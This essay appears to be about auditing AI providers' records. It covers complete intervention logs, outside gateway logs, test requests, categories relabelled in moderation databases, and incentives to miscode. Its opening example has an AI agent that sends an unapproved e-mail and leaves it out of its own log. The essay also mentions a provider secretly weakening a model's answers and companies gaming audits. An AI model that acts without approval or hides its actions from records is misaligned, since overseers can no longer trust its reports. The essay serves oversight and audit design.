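*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that records written only by the audited company can't establish that nothing is missing. The proof assumes that the company may omit events but doesn't invent any, and that any outside record-keeper is accurate and beyond the company's control.

Their example is a firm whose AI agent sends e-mails. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each external e-mail with an attachment before it is sent. In one possible history, the agent sends two approved e-mails and logs both. In another, it also sends a third without approval and doesn't log it.

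The agent's log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only that log has to reach the same verdict for both. Since the firm followed its policy in one case and broke it in the other, any verdict except "undecidable" would be wrong in one of them.

Signatures and hash chains can't reveal an e-mail that was never logged, because they only protect existing entries. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so later edits become visible. In the example, the agent's signed log contains three e-mails and passes verification, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four.

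Zhao and colleagues also cite *Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint that tested this on an agent's software by introducing 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the software's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

A firm's claim that it followed its policy is easier to disprove than to support. One unapproved e-mail in the gateway's log, checked against a complete list of approvals, is enough to show that the firm broke the policy. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any violation.

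Similarly, an auditor can't tell from a provider's records alone whether its intervention log is complete. A log of 600 blocks looks the same whether the filters made 600 blocks or 700, though this isn't evidence that providers leave blocks out.

"We log every block" is also too vague to test. Zhao and colleagues would have the company fix four things before anyone reads the records:

| What to fix | Possible entry for an AI provider |
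|---|---|
| Policy and version | Logging rule, version 3: every block gets an entry within a minute |
| Actions and period | Output blocks for business customers in the EU, October 2026 |
| Records and who writes them | The provider's log; the customers' own gateway logs |
| Decision rule | One confirmed block without an entry contradicts the claim; support requires a match for every block |

If a provider claims to log every block, a single lost entry would disprove the claim. The provider might prefer to claim that it logs at least 99.9% of blocks, which an auditor could test with a sample.

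### Finding missing records

Sequence numbers are the simplest way to make missing log entries easy to spot. If the log goes from entry 1042 to 1044, somebody has to explain what happened to 1043. But a block that was never logged leaves no gap in the numbers, and a provider that deletes an entry can renumber the rest. It helps to number every request instead of every block and to give the customer the number, so that the customer could point to a request that has no entry.

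Providers can also send an outside party a hash of the whole log each night. If someone later edits or deletes an entry, the log will no longer match the hash. The hash can't reveal anything the provider left out before sending it.

*Third-party logging* can reveal blocks that the provider left out of its records. Many businesses already send their requests through gateway software such as Redpanda's or AISIX, which can record each request and its result. An auditor could pick 50 business customers at random, ask for their gateway logs and compare the request identifiers with the provider's records, looking for entries missing from either side. A block that only the customer recorded suggests an omission. If only the provider recorded a block, the entry might be duplicated or invented, or the customer's log might be incomplete. The auditor needs only identifiers, times and outcomes, so customers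 can withhold the text.

People who use a chatbot directly have no gateway, so the only record of a block outside the provider may be what they saw on the screen. Some interventions leave no outside trace. For example, when Anthropic secretly weakened some of Claude Fable 5's answers, its customers' logs would have recorded replies that looked ordinary.

*Test requests* work for chatbots too. An auditor sends requests that the filters usually block, records what happens to each, and later looks for them in the provider's log. If the auditor saw 200 blocks and the log contains 190 of them, about 5% of such blocks are missing, give or take 3 points. If the log contains all 200, the missing share is probably below 1.5%, by the same 3/n rule.

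The tests have to look like ordinary traffic, because a provider could log an auditor's requests more carefully than everyone else's. This is difficult for dangerous subjects because realistic requests could get the account banned, while a specially approved account would reveal the auditor. Harmless questions that filters tend to block, like the veterinary laboratory's, are a reasonable compromise.

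People without access to the log can still detect changes by sending test requests. In their regular checks, Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 refused much more Israel-related text in August 2025 and that GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September. OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai and colleagues point to events in the news at the time but don't claim to know the cause. Repeating each request ten or twenty times would help rule out chance.

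*Comparison with other sources* can expose large gaps with little effort. Papaevangelou and Votta note that X submitted 466,000 statements to the EU database while reporting more than 2 million moderation actions for the same period. However, X produced both sets of figures, and a match between two sources from the same company wouldn't prove that either is complete.

Matching with customers' gateway logs is probably the best of these methods for business traffic. Test requests are the most practical method for chatbots, though they cover only the kinds of blocks the auditor thinks to test.

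### Sudden moves between categories

A provider can change how it uses its codes without changing the list. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions a day, and its shares look like this (the figures are invented):

| Category | Week before | Week after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful speech | 50% | 22% | −28 |
| Other breach of terms | 30% | 57% | +27 |
| Scams | 12% | 13% | +1 |
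| Everything else | 8% | 8% | 0 |

Outsiders can judge a change in a code's share better by comparing it with how much that share normally moves from week to week than by running a standard significance test. With a million decisions a day, the test would flag even a change of 0.2 percentage points. If the share for harmful speech usually moves by 2 points, a fall of 28 points needs an explanation.

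If the total number of decisions stayed the same, relabelling is more likely than a change in users' behaviour, because users would have had to post much less harmful speech and, at the same moment, commit about as many extra breaches of some other kind. The auditor should still check whether the platform introduced a new filter, rewrote a rule or changed its code list that week.

The data collection could also be at fault. Papaevangelou and Votta had to restart their downloads from the EU database because of unannounced changes to how it compiles data.

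The best test is to take, say, 200 records from each week, remove the dates and codes, and have the same coders label them all. If they find about 50% harmful speech in both weeks, the platform changed its labels. If they find 50% and 22%, the content changed.

#### TikTok in October 2023

TikTok may have made a switch like this. *TikTok DSA Statement of Reasons*, a web page by Checkstep, which sells moderation services, has a chart of TikTok's statements in the EU database. According to Checkstep, TikTok appeared to switch categories on 24 October 2023, mainly between "Illegal or harmful speech" and "Scope of platform service". Checkstep guesses that TikTok wanted to hide how much harmful speech it was removing.

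No published study confirms the switch. Trujillo and colleagues found that "Scope of platform service" was TikTok's most common category over the 100 days they studied. That fits Checkstep's account, but it would also fit if TikTok had used the category heavily from the first day. Kaushal and colleagues' sample begins in November, too late to show whether TikTok switched.

Daily shares for October would show whether the switch happened. The Commission keeps files available for public download for only 540 days, so someone would now have to use a saved copy. Even then, the data wouldn't reveal the motive. The database was only a month old then, and TikTok could have been correcting a mistake in how it had mapped its rules to the categories.

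#### Using the other fields

When one category rises suddenly, the rest of the record can help explain why. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) compared the statements behind several spikes in 2024 with the same platform's statements from the surrounding days. LinkedIn mostly moderated advertisements, but on 8 May it mainly acted against illegitimate job offers. A spike at YouTube on 21 July consisted mostly of advertisements for "other restricted businesses", all handled automatically. The statements didn't identify the businesses, so the researchers couldn't rule out a link to that summer's European elections.

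A spike at LinkedIn on 11 September was easier to interpret because the platform had used the specific category for elections. Shahi and colleagues conclude that the spike was related to the elections, partly because LinkedIn acted about 45 days after users posted the comments, which they place in mid-July, between the Parliament elections in June and the vote for Commission president on 18 July. But 45 days before 11 September is 28 July, ten days after that vote. The category is good evidence that the comments were about an election, but the timing adds little.

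### Reasons to choose the wrong code

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people from 21 countries who worked with or managed algorithmic systems. Twenty-three said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent said people made bulk changes before audits to meet performance targets. A nightly hash held by an outside party would have exposed those changes.

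Brandes's summary goes further than the survey does on favourable categorising and falsified records. Chappidi and colleagues list these as things people *may* do, not things that respondents reported. The participants also came from many industries, and 16 of the 100 said their organisation had to record information it would rather not. The survey is good evidence that people resist record-keeping, but it provides little evidence of how often anyone miscodes an event, at AI companies or elsewhere.

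Still, it isn't hard to see where the temptations would lie.

| Pressure | Likely miscoding | Possible counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| The provider wants to look responsible | Commercial refusals get safety codes | Publish the direction of errors as well as the rate |
| A team has a target for fewer mistaken blocks | Reviewers mark wrongful blocks as correct | Give the review to people without that target |
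| Some codes lead to a report to a regulator | Serious events get milder codes | Punish concealment more than a high count |
| The provider can charge for some refusals | Free refusals get billable codes | Sample billable codes more heavily and refund errors |
| The provider limits the use of "other" | Coders force events into named categories | Check small categories that suddenly grow |

None of this is evidence that a provider has miscoded anything, and a one-sided pattern of errors doesn't prove intent. If two categories overlap, honest coders may all favor the same one, as Ranucci and colleagues argue about the EU's list. The definitions need fixing if coders with no stake in the result make the same choices.

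Punishments can also backfire. If a regulator treats every high count as a failure, providers have a reason to log less. Honesty would be less risky if providers could correct old codes without penalty, provided that they did so before an audit and kept the original entries.

The timing of audits can also affect how quickly they detect problems. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulates companies that try to game repeated audits, with each round representing six months. When a company let its reporting drift, a schedule with random checks detected the problem after an average of 1.3 rounds (about eight months), regular checks after 2.0 (one year), and a single audit after 5.0 (two and a half years). The simulation isn't fitted to real companies' data, so the ranking is more useful than the exact delays.

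### What auditors can see in 2026

Most of these checks need access that only the provider can give, and the arrangements in place by late 2026 vary a good deal.

Under Article 37 of the DSA, very large platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors all relevant data. For a social media platform, that data includes the records behind its statements of reasons. Whether ChatGPT's auditors will be entitled to logs of blocked answers may depend on how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers.

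Some evaluators now work inside AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. This access may or may not include intervention logs, since companies don't let every employee read customers' conversations.

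In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope. An organisation that studies how a model behaves in tests might never need to see a log of real blocks. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

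Both arrangements are voluntary, and both concern the safety of the companies' models more than the accuracy of their records. To check reason codes, an evaluator would need an agreement that gives access to the full log and a random sample of the text, including delivered answers. The agreement would also need to let the evaluator publish the error rate, because otherwise a company could keep an embarrassing figure private.

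The Illinois audits start in 2028. If a developer keeps its decision records for two years but the text for only 60 days, an auditor who starts in January 2028 could count codes back to January 2026 but check their accuracy only from November 2027. To let that auditor test whether a code still means what it meant in 2026, the developer would have to start saving a small random sample of the text each month, beginning now.
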